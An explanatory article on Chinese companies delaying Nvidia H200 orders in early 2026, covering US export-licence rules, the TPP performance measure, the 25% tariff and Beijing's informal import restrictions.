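# Chinese buyers' hold on Nvidia H200 orders in early 2026

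## The H200, US export licences and the H20 precedent

The H200 is an artificial intelligence (AI) chip that the American company Nvidia sells for data centres. Nvidia needs the US government's permission to export it to China, and until late 2025 the government's policy was to refuse. On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration said it would allow sales to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. In early February 2026 news reports citing unnamed sources said those customers were not placing orders until they knew whether Washington would grant the licences, and on what conditions.

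Chinese buyers are holding back on H200 orders even though China's AI companies are short of computing power and McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls the H200 the most powerful AI chip Washington has ever approved for export to China. Part of the explanation is how Washington handled a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, in 2025. Within about four months, it stopped H20 exports, let them resume, and then asked for a cut of the sales.

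### What the chip does

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and running it means repeatedly multiplying big tables of those numbers. A data-centre AI chip does many of these multiplications at once. Companies wire the chips into clusters and use them for training, in which the computer adjusts the model's numbers using huge amounts of data, and for inference, in which the finished model answers requests. Training is usually limited by processing speed, while inference is more often limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can fetch numbers from its memory. This distinction comes from the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a think-tank analysis that is critical of the exports but has the most careful chip comparisons.

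The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation and has the same processor as the older H100. Nvidia lists 141 gigabytes of memory, a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second and a top speed of 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than numbers stored in more bits but faster to process. The memory has nearly twice the capacity and 1.4 times the bandwidth of the H100's, so the gain is mostly in inference.

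Blackwell is the generation after Hopper. According to the Institute for Progress, a server with eight Blackwell B200 chips has about 1.7 times the memory bandwidth of an eight-chip H200 server and 2.25 times its 8-bit speed. Counterpoint Research's *Can NVIDIA GPUs Fit into China’s AI Chip Self-sufficiency Plan?* (2025) uses Nvidia's data to put the B200 at 3.1 times the H200's throughput, and Nvidia has marketed Blackwell systems as thirty times better at inference. The Institute for Progress points out that the thirtyfold figure assumes 4-bit arithmetic for Blackwell and 8-bit for Hopper, uses a workload in which dozens of chips must exchange data very quickly, and compares chip with chip although an H200 costs less. The institute found that the two generations perform nearly equally per dollar on many inference jobs. It estimated that a Chinese laboratory using H200s could match an American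 training cluster for about 50% more money. Hopper chips were not yet obsolete in December 2025, when 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on them.

The H20 is also a Hopper chip. For the Chinese market, Nvidia reduced its processing speed to 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second to meet US export limits. It remained good value for some inference work. Before the H200 decision, it was the most powerful chip Chinese firms could legally buy, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

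### Total processing performance

US export rules sort chips mainly by a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that issues export licences, adopted it in October 2023 after companies complained that the previous measure never defined an "operation". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the formula:

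TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate computations (D = A × B + C) the chip can do each second. The formula includes a 2 because each computation contains a multiplication and an addition, which manufacturers' datasheets count as separate operations. In practice, TPP is therefore the datasheet speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits. A chip that does 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest score counts.

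A data-centre chip needs a licence for export to China if its total processing performance is 4,800 or more. Lower thresholds apply to chips that pack a lot of processing into a small area of silicon. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) restated the export-control entry for these chips and kept the 4,800 threshold. The restatement corrected the entry's table to match a worldwide licence requirement already in the regulations.

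The speed listed on Nvidia's H200 page, 3,958, is not the one used to calculate TPP. It assumes sparsity, a feature that doubles the chip's nominal speed by skipping zeros when a table of numbers has enough of them in the right pattern. TPP is based on the "dense" speed, which excludes sparsity and is 1,979.

| Chip | Dense 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP at 8 bits | Multiple of the H20 |
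|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 1 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 6.7 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 15.2 |

The H200 scores more than three times the main licensing threshold. Another of the 2023 limits begins at 2,400, and the H20 scores 32 points below it, almost certainly by design.

The table also shows why published comparisons of the two chips disagree. The Institute for Progress makes the H200 "almost 6x" as powerful as the H20, and the Institute for Security and Technology also uses a factor of six. Both are in line with the chips' dense speeds, though the exact ratio is 6.7. (The "almost 6x" may count only the increase, which is 5.7.) TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) arrives at 13 times by dividing 3,958, an H200 figure with sparsity, by 296, an H20 figure without it, which doubles the gap. The lower ratio is the right one for export comparisons.

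TPP overstates Blackwell's advantage over Hopper because it counts one 8-bit operation as exactly two 4-bit operations, and Hopper chips cannot calculate in 4 bits. The B300, the top Blackwell chip, scores 54,000 on its 4-bit speed and 36,000 on its 8-bit speed, so an H200 has 29% of its power by the first score and 44% by the second. In late 2025 the Institute for Progress knew of no leading laboratory that was getting the benefit of Blackwell's full 4-bit speed in training, so 44% was the fairer figure for training at the time. TPP also ignores memory bandwidth, which became very important in April 2025.

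### How an exporter gets a licence

The seller applies to BIS, stating which chips it wants to ship, how powerful they are and who will receive them. The State, Defense and Energy departments then join Commerce in an interagency review, where they can argue for refusal or tighter terms. Licences usually carry conditions. A common one is a know-your-customer requirement, under which the seller or the buyer must identify and check whoever will use the chips, including remote users.

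In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, along with other chips below set limits on total processing performance and memory bandwidth. Under case-by-case review, officials judge each application on its merits instead of starting from refusal and requiring the applicant to persuade them otherwise. BIS expected the change to bring about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. But the rule describes the new policy as "discretionary", so BIS can still refuse an exporter that meets every requirement.

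A seller applying for a licence to export AI chips must submit a purchase order or an equivalent contract, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, a reprint of the licensing regulation as it stood in August 2026. BIS will then generally license no more than the quantity on that order. The buyer has to place the order before knowing the licence terms, but the regulation lets the parties make it contingent on approval. A Chinese company could therefore sign for a given number of H200s, let Nvidia apply, and owe nothing if the licence never came. Such an order is a much weaker commitment than a binding purchase order, and a report that customers have "ordered" chips may mean either.

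### The H20 in 2025

The H20's TPP was low enough that it needed no licence, but on 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed one anyway. NVIDIA (2025), a stock-market filing, disclosed that the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips) or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia had designed the H20 around the published limits, but the new requirement was based on bandwidth instead. On 14 April the government added that the requirement would last for the "indefinite future". Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* noted that week that nobody outside the government could tell whether it meant to grant any licences.

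The $5.5 billion in that headline was a forecast, which Nvidia had worded as "up to approximately" that amount. Nvidia booked a charge of $4.5 billion, according to its quarterly results of 28 May (NVIDIA, 2025). The charge covered H20 stock it no longer expected to sell and purchases it had already promised its suppliers. Nvidia's adjusted gross margin for the quarter was 61.0%, and would have been 71.3% without the charge.

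Nvidia also lost sales. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s, about a tenth of its total revenue that quarter, before the licence requirement took effect, and it could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion more in the following quarter, against forecast revenue of $45 billion.

In July, after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration reversed course and assured the company that it could resume shipments. Becher recounts the reversal in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, along with the government's surprise announcement in August that it would take 15% of the proceeds from these sales. Charging a company for permission to export a particular product had no obvious precedent, but the 25% charge on the H200 soon applied the same idea. Licensing continued after the July assurance. In December the Institute for Progress still described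 the H20 as needing a licence, with approvals only for limited quantities.

By then Beijing had become an obstacle too. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20. Chinese state media warned that foreign chips might be tracked or shut down from abroad. Nvidia denied any wrongdoing. In August a commentary in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, asked how China could trust the company without convincing proof of security. Accounts differ on what Chinese authorities did next. Becher writes that they warned companies not to buy US chips, while the Institute for Progress writes that regulators banned H20 imports outright, ostensibly to help domestic chipmakers. In October Huang said Nvidia's share of China's advanced AI chip market had fallen from about 95% to zero. Counterpoint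 Research attributes the collapse to US export rules. Those rules surely started it, but Washington had moved in July to allow sales again, so by October they cannot have been the whole cause.

The H20 restrictions were expensive for Nvidia because of their timing. Chipmakers make commitments to suppliers long before they deliver anything, and the US government closed the Chinese market to the H20 within a few days. Nvidia had designed the chip primarily for China, so it had few other places to sell the stock. The H200 is safer because customers elsewhere also use it. Even so, having just written off $4.5 billion, Nvidia has good reason to want its Chinese customers to carry more of the risk next time.

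In *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a survey of Chinese commentary on the H200, Wang and Delach call the H20 the clearest proof that access granted today "can be quickly withdrawn tomorrow". When exports stopped, the chips already in data centres kept working, but firms that had built their systems around the H20 could no longer count on the next delivery. That matters a good deal to a company halfway through building a cluster. In December 2025 the state newspaper *Economic Daily* argued that a temporary loosening could not repair the distrust that erratic US policy had created, and that Chinese firms would keep worrying about interrupted supply.

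This evidence reflects official and semi-official opinion, not necessarily the views of the people who buy chips at Chinese technology companies. State newspapers have reasons to talk down an American product while Beijing is promoting domestic ones. Wang and Delach also report that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of the largest potential customers, still hoped to get H200s.

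## December 2025 to January 2026: Washington writes the licence conditions

President Donald Trump announced the H200 decision on Truth Social on the afternoon of 8 December 2025. In the message, reproduced in *Donald J. Trump Truth Social Post* (TrumpDailyPosts, 2025), he said Washington would let Nvidia ship H200s to "approved customers in China, and other Countries", subject to national security conditions, and that "$25% [sic] will be paid to the United States of America". He wrote that China's leader, Xi Jinping, had responded positively. He also promised AMD, Intel and other American chipmakers the same approach once the Commerce Department had finalised the details, according to the text quoted in EyeShenzhen's *Trump OKs sales of Nvidia H200 AI chips to China* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the permission did not cover Blackwell chips or the next generation, Rubin.

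Trump did not explain who would count as an approved customer or, as TechCentral.ie pointed out, how the payment would work. His post also did not change any regulation. For another five weeks, BIS's written policy was still to presume refusal of H200 applications for China.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang says the 25% figure came from bargaining with Trump. He spoke under oath to the chairmen of two House committees on 1 December 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). In the passage quoted by Cameron (2026) in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, Huang said that Trump opened at 50%, that he himself suggested 15%, the rate for the H20, and that Trump decided on 25%. This is one party's recollection a year later, and by the chairmen's count Huang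 answered "I do not recall" 138 times.

### The reasoning behind the choice

Most of what is known about the administration's reasoning comes from unnamed officials. Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) relied on one person familiar with the deliberations, who said Trump saw a lower security risk in the H200 because Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, already offered AI systems with comparable performance. Officials had weighed options ranging from exporting no AI chips to exporting everything, which would have flooded the Chinese market and overwhelmed Huawei.

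The Huawei product they examined was the CloudMatrix 384, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*. It links 384 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips into one system. Comparing whole systems shows little about the individual chips, since a manufacturer can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Axios' *What to know about Nvidia's Chinese competitors* (2025) noted the same week that Nvidia still had clearly more powerful chips. The Institute for Security and Technology also cites an estimate that the eventual rule would let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026. Huawei may well have had a system that matched Nvidia's, but China could not build enough of them to make the H200 unimportant.

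Officials also wanted to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. According to Outlook Business' *Trump Greenlights Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China to Counter Huawei*, administration aides aimed to preserve a lead of roughly 18 months for American buyers while Chinese developers kept using US products. Albergotti (2025), who first reported the decision in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*, adds that some in the White House thought the existing controls had more or less failed. They saw the H20 episode as a win for Huawei because Beijing's resistance to the chip had spared Huawei the competition, and they hoped Beijing would accept a stronger chip.

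These two arguments are hard to reconcile. Chinese companies would have little reason to stay with Nvidia if Huawei's systems were as good, and selling an H200 good enough to win customers from Huawei would add to what China could do. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, supported the policy but had doubts within days. He said on 12 December that the Chinese were "rejecting our chips", according to Bloomberg's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

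### Which chips and destinations qualify

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its rule on 13 January 2026, and it took effect two days later. In its announcement, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". The announcement did not mention Huawei.

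To get case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832 (about 75% of the limit) and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second (about 74%). Blackwell's B200, with a TPP of 36,000, does not. The rule names one other qualifying chip, AMD's MI325X. It is much closer to the limits, and BIS probably set them to include it.

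The bandwidth limit covers all traffic between a chip and its memory, whether or not the memory is in the same package. A manufacturer cannot get under the limit by moving some of the memory out of the package. When the government restricted the H20, the regulations had no bandwidth limit for exporters to look up.

According to the rule's summary, the chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. This excludes any new chip designed only for China, like those Nvidia had made in response to earlier limits. In his post, Trump had complained that American companies had to build "degraded" products that nobody wanted.

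The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (2026), BIS still presumes it will refuse shipments of the same chips from other countries, as well as shipments to sites outside China for companies headquartered there. Under this policy, ByteDance could therefore hope to get H200s for a data centre in China but not for one in Malaysia.

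### American supply and the volume cap

The applicant, normally the seller, must supply a nine-part certification. If it neither does so nor commits to doing so before export, BIS returns to a presumption of denial.

Some of the conditions protect American customers. Nvidia must show that exporting the H200s would not delay any existing or new order from a customer in the United States, allowing for normal lead times. This condition covers all of Nvidia's advanced chips, so delaying a Blackwell order would also violate it. Nvidia must also certify that making chips for China will not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users. Nvidia can easily meet that requirement by selling H200s already in stock, but a new production run for China is harder to justify while American customers are waiting for chips from the same factories.

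Another part limits the volume. Published descriptions of the cap differ, partly because the rule describes it in two ways. The explanatory preamble compares shipments: those to China and Macau may be no more than 50% of those to customers in the United States. The binding text compares total processing performance:

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% × TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States

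For a single model, the two versions give the same answer because every chip has the same TPP, which is 15,832 for the H200. One estimate puts US sales of the H200 at about 2 million, so the ceiling for China would be half that, or about 1 million. This is close to the estimate of just under a million that the Institute for Security and Technology cites.

The cap compares sales of "the same" product, which the rule identifies by its TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power consumption. The H100 has different memory, so American sales of it do not raise the H200 ceiling, and neither do Blackwell sales. If Blackwell counted, every million B200s sold in the United States would make room for about 1.14 million more H200s in China. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), a law firm's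 summary, gives the 50% ratio without saying that it applies product by product.

American sales count from the product's first shipment to commercial customers until the date of the licence application. The one-million figure is therefore cumulative, not annual. Another 100,000 H200s sold in the United States would raise it by 50,000, although American buyers were already moving to Blackwell. Chips that American companies install in data centres abroad do not count, because the text requires use in the United States.

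The certification covers total exports to China, so all Chinese buyers of H200s share one ceiling. The rule does not specify how BIS should divide it among them, or whether licensed chips that Nvidia has not yet shipped count towards it. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China out of 3.4 million requested, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Cameron puts the H200's share at nearly 580,000.

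### What the buyer has to disclose

Much of the certification depends on information that only the Chinese customer has. The customer must describe its physical security and know-your-customer procedures, and Nvidia passes both descriptions to BIS.

Customers that rent out computing power, such as Alibaba and other cloud companies, face heavier demands. They must give Nvidia a list of the remote users they intend to serve who are in, or have their headquarters in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. A Chinese cloud company would therefore be giving the US government, through Nvidia, a list of its intended Chinese customers for the chips. Mayer Brown expects the list to include legal names, addresses and ownership.

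A cloud company and its customers may not transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips, the numbers that training produces, to any user not disclosed in the licence application unless BIS authorises it. They also may not give a prohibited party remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The rule does not mention open publication, but read literally it would seem to prevent a cloud company from publishing the weights of a model it had trained on licensed H200s, and a buyer would want to settle that before ordering.

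Nvidia must also confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. Neither military users nor organisations on the Entity List, BIS's main list of restricted foreign organisations, may buy the chips or use them remotely. The rule uses BIS's own definitions of a military user and does not refer to the Pentagon's separate list of Chinese military companies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) criticises the approval of sales to Alibaba and Tencent, which are both on the Pentagon's list.

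BIS has committed to checking the certifications "routinely", by any method it thinks appropriate. The Institute for Security and Technology doubts that BIS can do this inside China, where a buyer can move chips after they arrive or hide the real user behind a shell company. The disclosures still give BIS something to compare with later evidence, but buyers must hand over sensitive commercial information before learning whether they will get any chips.

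### Testing in the United States

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must check the chips' total processing performance, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity against the licence application. The laboratory may test a representative sample that it chooses. It must have its headquarters in the United States, be free of Chinese control and have no financial stake in any party to the transaction.

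BIS can disqualify a laboratory "at any time and for any reason". If it does, exporters using that laboratory lose case-by-case review until they tell BIS they have found another. A delivery could therefore stall even if neither Nvidia nor its customer had done anything wrong.

The stated purpose of testing the chips in the United States is to verify their performance, but it also allows the United States to charge a tariff on them. The H200 is made in Taiwan and would otherwise have no reason to go through the United States on its way to China. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, BIS required the detour so that the United States could collect its 25%.

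### How the 25% charge works

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a 25% fee for permission to sell chips to China looks very much like one. Presidents have wide powers over imports, however. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets a president restrict or tax imports that threaten national security, after a Commerce Department investigation.

Trump used that power on 14 January, the day after BIS issued its rule. The White House proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) puts a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips from 15 January. It exempts chips for American data centres, repairs, research, start-ups, public bodies and several other domestic uses, so the tariff applies mostly to chips that are imported into the United States and then re-exported.

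The proclamation justifies the tariff by citing American dependence on foreign chips and does not mention sales to China. It attributes the 25% rate to a recommendation from the Commerce Secretary, whose report reached Trump on 22 December. But Trump had announced that rate in a post two weeks earlier and, according to Huang, had bargained over it with Nvidia. Mayer Brown concludes that the tariff "essentially implements" the post. A court might still ask whether a tax that falls mainly on goods bound for China is in substance an export tax.

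An annex specifies the chips by performance, in two narrow bands that Mayer Brown sets out. The H200 falls inside the first.

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for case-by-case review | below 21,000 | below 6,500 |
| Tariff, first band | 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 |
| Tariff, second band | 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |

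Supply Chain Dive reports that a White House fact sheet names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as the main targets. The second band appears to have been set to cover the MI325X.

The tariff and the BIS rule work only in combination. Nvidia could avoid the tariff by shipping H200s straight from Taiwan to China, but BIS reviews licence applications for such shipments with a presumption of denial. To get case-by-case review, Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States for testing, and the tariff applies because they are not for American use. Importers can often reclaim the duty on goods they re-export, through a refund called drawback, but the proclamation rules that out. Sending the chips to a foreign trade zone, which US customs law generally treats as outside the country for duty purposes, should not help either, because the BIS rule requires testing in the "customs territory of the United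 States".

Mayer Brown notes that the tariff also applies to H200s that a company imports into the United States and then sells to a customer outside China, for example in France. That company can avoid the tariff by shipping the chips directly from Taiwan, but an exporter to China cannot.

The tariff also differs slightly from the quarter of revenue that Trump announced, because it is 25% of the declared import value, which may not match the price the Chinese customer pays. The duty on a chip declared at $100 is $25. The government receives a quarter of the sale if Nvidia absorbs the duty and charges $100, but a fifth if Nvidia adds the duty to the price and charges $125. Neither the proclamation nor the BIS rule specifies how the seller and the buyer should share the cost.

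The duty also creates a timing risk because it applies when the chips enter the United States, before they go on to China. If the sale then collapses, there is no drawback to claim, and either Nvidia or its customer bears the loss.

### What remained undecided

The rule granted no licences and gives officials few fixed standards for reviewing applications. Its preamble calls for "rigorous" customer screening and its summary for "sufficient" security, without defining either. It does not identify the approved customers mentioned in Trump's post or set a deadline for answering an application. In mid-January, a Chinese company could tell that the H200 qualified for review, but not whether its own screening would satisfy Washington or when it would find out.

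The policy could also change. BIS had issued the rule without a public comment period, as export-control law allows, and could tighten it the same way. The proclamation required the Commerce Secretary to report on the market for data-centre chips by 1 July 2026 so that Trump could consider changing the tariff. In Congress, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had introduced a bill that would require 30 days' notice to Congress before BIS licensed advanced AI chips for China. Expert witnesses and members of both parties were overwhelmingly sceptical of the administration's approach at his committee's hearing on 14 January, according to Mayer Brown.

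BIS could also attach conditions to an individual licence beyond those in the rule. By early February, the State Department was reportedly pressing for tougher conditions.

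## December 2025 to January 2026: Beijing limits purchases, then approves some

Exporting an H200 to China requires a US licence, and the Chinese buyer also needs its own government's permission to import the chip. In late January, two weeks after BIS made licences possible, Reuters still described Beijing's hesitation as the main barrier to shipments. By then Chinese regulators had discussed allowing limited access, told companies to buy only if necessary, and approved more than 400,000 chips for three companies.

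Beijing published no rule like the one BIS issued. Nearly everything known about its policy comes from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, Bloomberg, the *Financial Times* and The Information, a technology news site.

### What Chinese officials said in public

On 9 December 2025, the day after Trump's post in Washington, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Foreign Ministry whether China would let companies buy the H200. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the ministry had "taken note of the relevant reports" and that China favoured cooperation that benefits both countries (Zhitong Finance, 2025). On 29 January another reporter asked Guo to confirm that Beijing had approved the first imports. Guo replied that the ministry had already answered such questions several times and suggested asking the responsible authorities (Bai, *中国已批准进口首批英伟达H200人工智能芯片?*, in the state-run *Global Times*). Reuters asked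 the customs administration, the industry and commerce ministries and the state planning agency at various points in January, but none had replied when its stories came out.

No Chinese official publicly confirmed the restrictions or the approvals. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2026), an entry in a database of trade-policy measures, records the January restriction as a barrier to imports but marks its legal instrument as "unclear". Companies could learn the rules only from what officials told them privately.

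### December: an approval process under discussion

The first report of Chinese limits appeared within a day of Trump's announcement. Two people told the *Financial Times* that regulators were discussing ways to allow limited access to the H200. Buyers would probably have to submit a request and explain why domestic suppliers could not meet their needs. Regulators had not made a final decision. The consultancy Trivium China quoted the report in *China thinks twice about allowing imports of advanced Nvidia chips* (2025). It thought Beijing was unlikely to let in H200s on a large scale, partly because Beijing had blocked purchases of the weaker H20 that summer.

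David Sacks' remark that month about China rejecting the chips is not separate confirmation, because he was citing news reports, according to Bloomberg.

Later in December, Nvidia told Chinese clients that it aimed to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from stock before the Lunar New Year holiday in mid-February, according to LexisNexis' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February*, which reproduces a Reuters report. Beijing had not yet approved any purchases.

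### January: from a pause to "basically a ban for now"

In the first week of January, The Information reported that Chinese officials had asked some technology companies to pause their H200 orders. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing tells companies to pause H200 purchases* describes the pause as temporary, while the government worked out how companies could buy foreign chips without hurting domestic chipmakers. Officials also wanted to stop companies from stockpiling H200s before the government made its decision, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026).

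Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not expect Beijing to announce a decision. "It's just going to be purchase orders", he said on 6 January, as reported in The Standard's *Nvidia CEO says purchase orders not formal declaration will signal Chinese approval*. He reasoned that if orders came, the customers must have permission to place them.

Bloomberg's sources were more optimistic on 8 January. They expected Beijing to approve imports for commercial use that quarter, though it would bar the military, government agencies, state-owned enterprises and operators of critical infrastructure. Alibaba and ByteDance were each ready to order more than 200,000 chips.

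Within a week the instructions became much stricter. On 13 January officials summoned technology companies to meetings and told them not to buy H200s unless necessary. That week customs authorities also told customs agents that the chips were not permitted to enter China. Both claims come from a Reuters report of 14 January, published in The Standard as *Chinas customs agents told Nvidias H200 chips are not permitted sources say*, which cites three people for the customs instruction. One source said the officials' wording was so severe that "it is basically a ban for now", but added that this might change. The officials gave no reasons and did not say whether the measure was formal or temporary. Reuters could not determine whether it covered existing orders or only new ones.

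Officials held those meetings on the same date that BIS issued its rule in Washington.

The instructions soon led suppliers of H200 parts to stop production, the *Financial Times* reported that week. The suppliers had been working around the clock to ship as early as March, and Nvidia had expected more than a million orders from China, according to a Reuters report reproduced by LexisNexis.

Analysts saw the block as a bargaining tactic. Trump was due to visit China in April, and Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group thought Beijing wanted larger concessions on technology controls, DW (2026) reported. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said Beijing believed that Washington was desperate to sell AI chips and would give way on export approvals. Beijing's quick reversal suggests that the block was a temporary measure rather than a settled ban.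 But it does not show that Beijing was bargaining, since none of the reports of the reversal mentions an American concession, and officials may have needed time to decide.

### Late January: more than 400,000 chips

On 23 January Bloomberg reported that regulators had given Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance approval "in principle" to prepare orders. The companies could now discuss details such as how many chips they needed (*China Tells Alibaba, Tech Firms to Ready Nvidia H200 Orders*, carried by Advisor Perspectives, 2026).

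Five days later, four people told Reuters that the three companies had permission to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total and that other firms were queuing for later rounds. The report, The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidias H200*, says officials were still deciding the conditions of the approvals. Space Daily's *Nvidia boss hopeful of China allowing chip sales* (2026) says the *Wall Street Journal* and other outlets also reported approvals that day.

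On 30 January Reuters reported that China had also conditionally approved purchases by DeepSeek, the Chinese start-up known for its low-cost AI models. Two people said that the industry and commerce ministries had approved all four companies, according to The Standard's *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidias H200 chips*. One of them said the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, would decide the conditions, which it had not yet set.

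The 400,000 chips were far fewer than Chinese companies wanted. Reuters reported in December that they had ordered more than two million, at about $27,000 each, when Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. Alibaba and ByteDance alone had been ready to order about as many as Beijing approved for them and Tencent together. In this first round, Beijing's limit was also tighter than the US volume cap, which was estimated to allow roughly one million H200s.

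On 29 January, Huang denied that Beijing had approved any purchases. He called the Reuters report "fake news" and said that Nvidia had received no formal purchase orders and that the Chinese government was still deciding, according to Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia H200 China sales await Beijing nod* (2026). He had just spent several days in China meeting customers and officials, and unlike Reuters' sources he spoke on the record. But the approvals went to the buyers, who could have had them without Nvidia knowing. If Nvidia had no formal orders at the end of January, the two million "orders" reported in December were probably requests or conditional commitments.

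The two accounts are compatible if the approvals were provisional. Reuters itself wrote in March, in a text reproduced by LexisNexis, that China had granted "preliminary" approval in January but that the conditions were unfinished. By the test Huang proposed on 6 January, Beijing had not yet approved anything. Nvidia had still sold no H200s to China as of 24 February, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

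### Whose terms were too restrictive?

The Reuters report of 28 January also cites a fifth source, who said "the licenses were too restrictive" and that customers were not yet turning the approvals into purchase orders. This is the earliest account of approved buyers holding back orders because of the licence terms, but the report does not specify which government's licences the source meant.

Reuters appears to have meant China's licence. The remark directly follows the passage on Beijing's conditions, and the "approvals" that customers were not using are the Chinese ones. Reuters also used "licence" for Chinese permission two days later, when it wrote that Huang believed China was still finalising it. Wang and Delach interpret the complaint the same way in their study of Chinese commentary.

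Some doubt remains because Washington also had draft terms by then. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report from 4 February, Washington had told Nvidia in about the third week of January that it would license sales to ByteDance, but Nvidia had not accepted the know-your-customer requirement. It is also a little odd to call terms too restrictive when the NDRC had not finished writing them, though buyers may well have seen a draft.

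Huang's comments to reporters in Taipei caused the same confusion. "The actual license for H200 is being finalised", he said, and he hoped that "also the Chinese government" would allow sales. Business Recorder's headline for a Reuters story, *Nvidia’s CEO says China is still finalising license for H200* (2026), attributes the licence to China, while Wu (2026), writing for Bloomberg in *Nvidia CEO says Chinese govt yet to approve H200 imports*, attributes it to the United States. Wu's reading is better because "also" implies that Chinese permission was separate from the licence. The fifth source may have used "licenses" as Huang did, but the published text more likely refers to Beijing's terms.

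### How Beijing could control purchases

The reports describe three ways of limiting imports, which could work together.

Customs clearance is the simplest way to control imports. Officials can block the chips by instructing the agents who handle import paperwork, and can lift the block just as quickly, without publishing anything. Refusing the chips at the border would be expensive, because the 25% US tariff would already have been due.

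The second method is to make each company justify its purchase. In mid-January, officials told some companies that they would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as research and development with universities, according to The Information. They did not define when a purchase was "necessary". According to The Decoder, the vagueness was probably deliberate, because it let Beijing loosen the policy later if Chinese AI models fell behind. It also left room for the approvals two weeks later, which went to large commercial companies, not university laboratories.

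The third is a quota requiring companies that import H200s to also buy a certain amount of Chinese-made chips. This would guarantee domestic chipmakers some sales even when their customers preferred Nvidia. Tom's Hardware suggests that companies could use the domestic chips for inference and keep the H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest.

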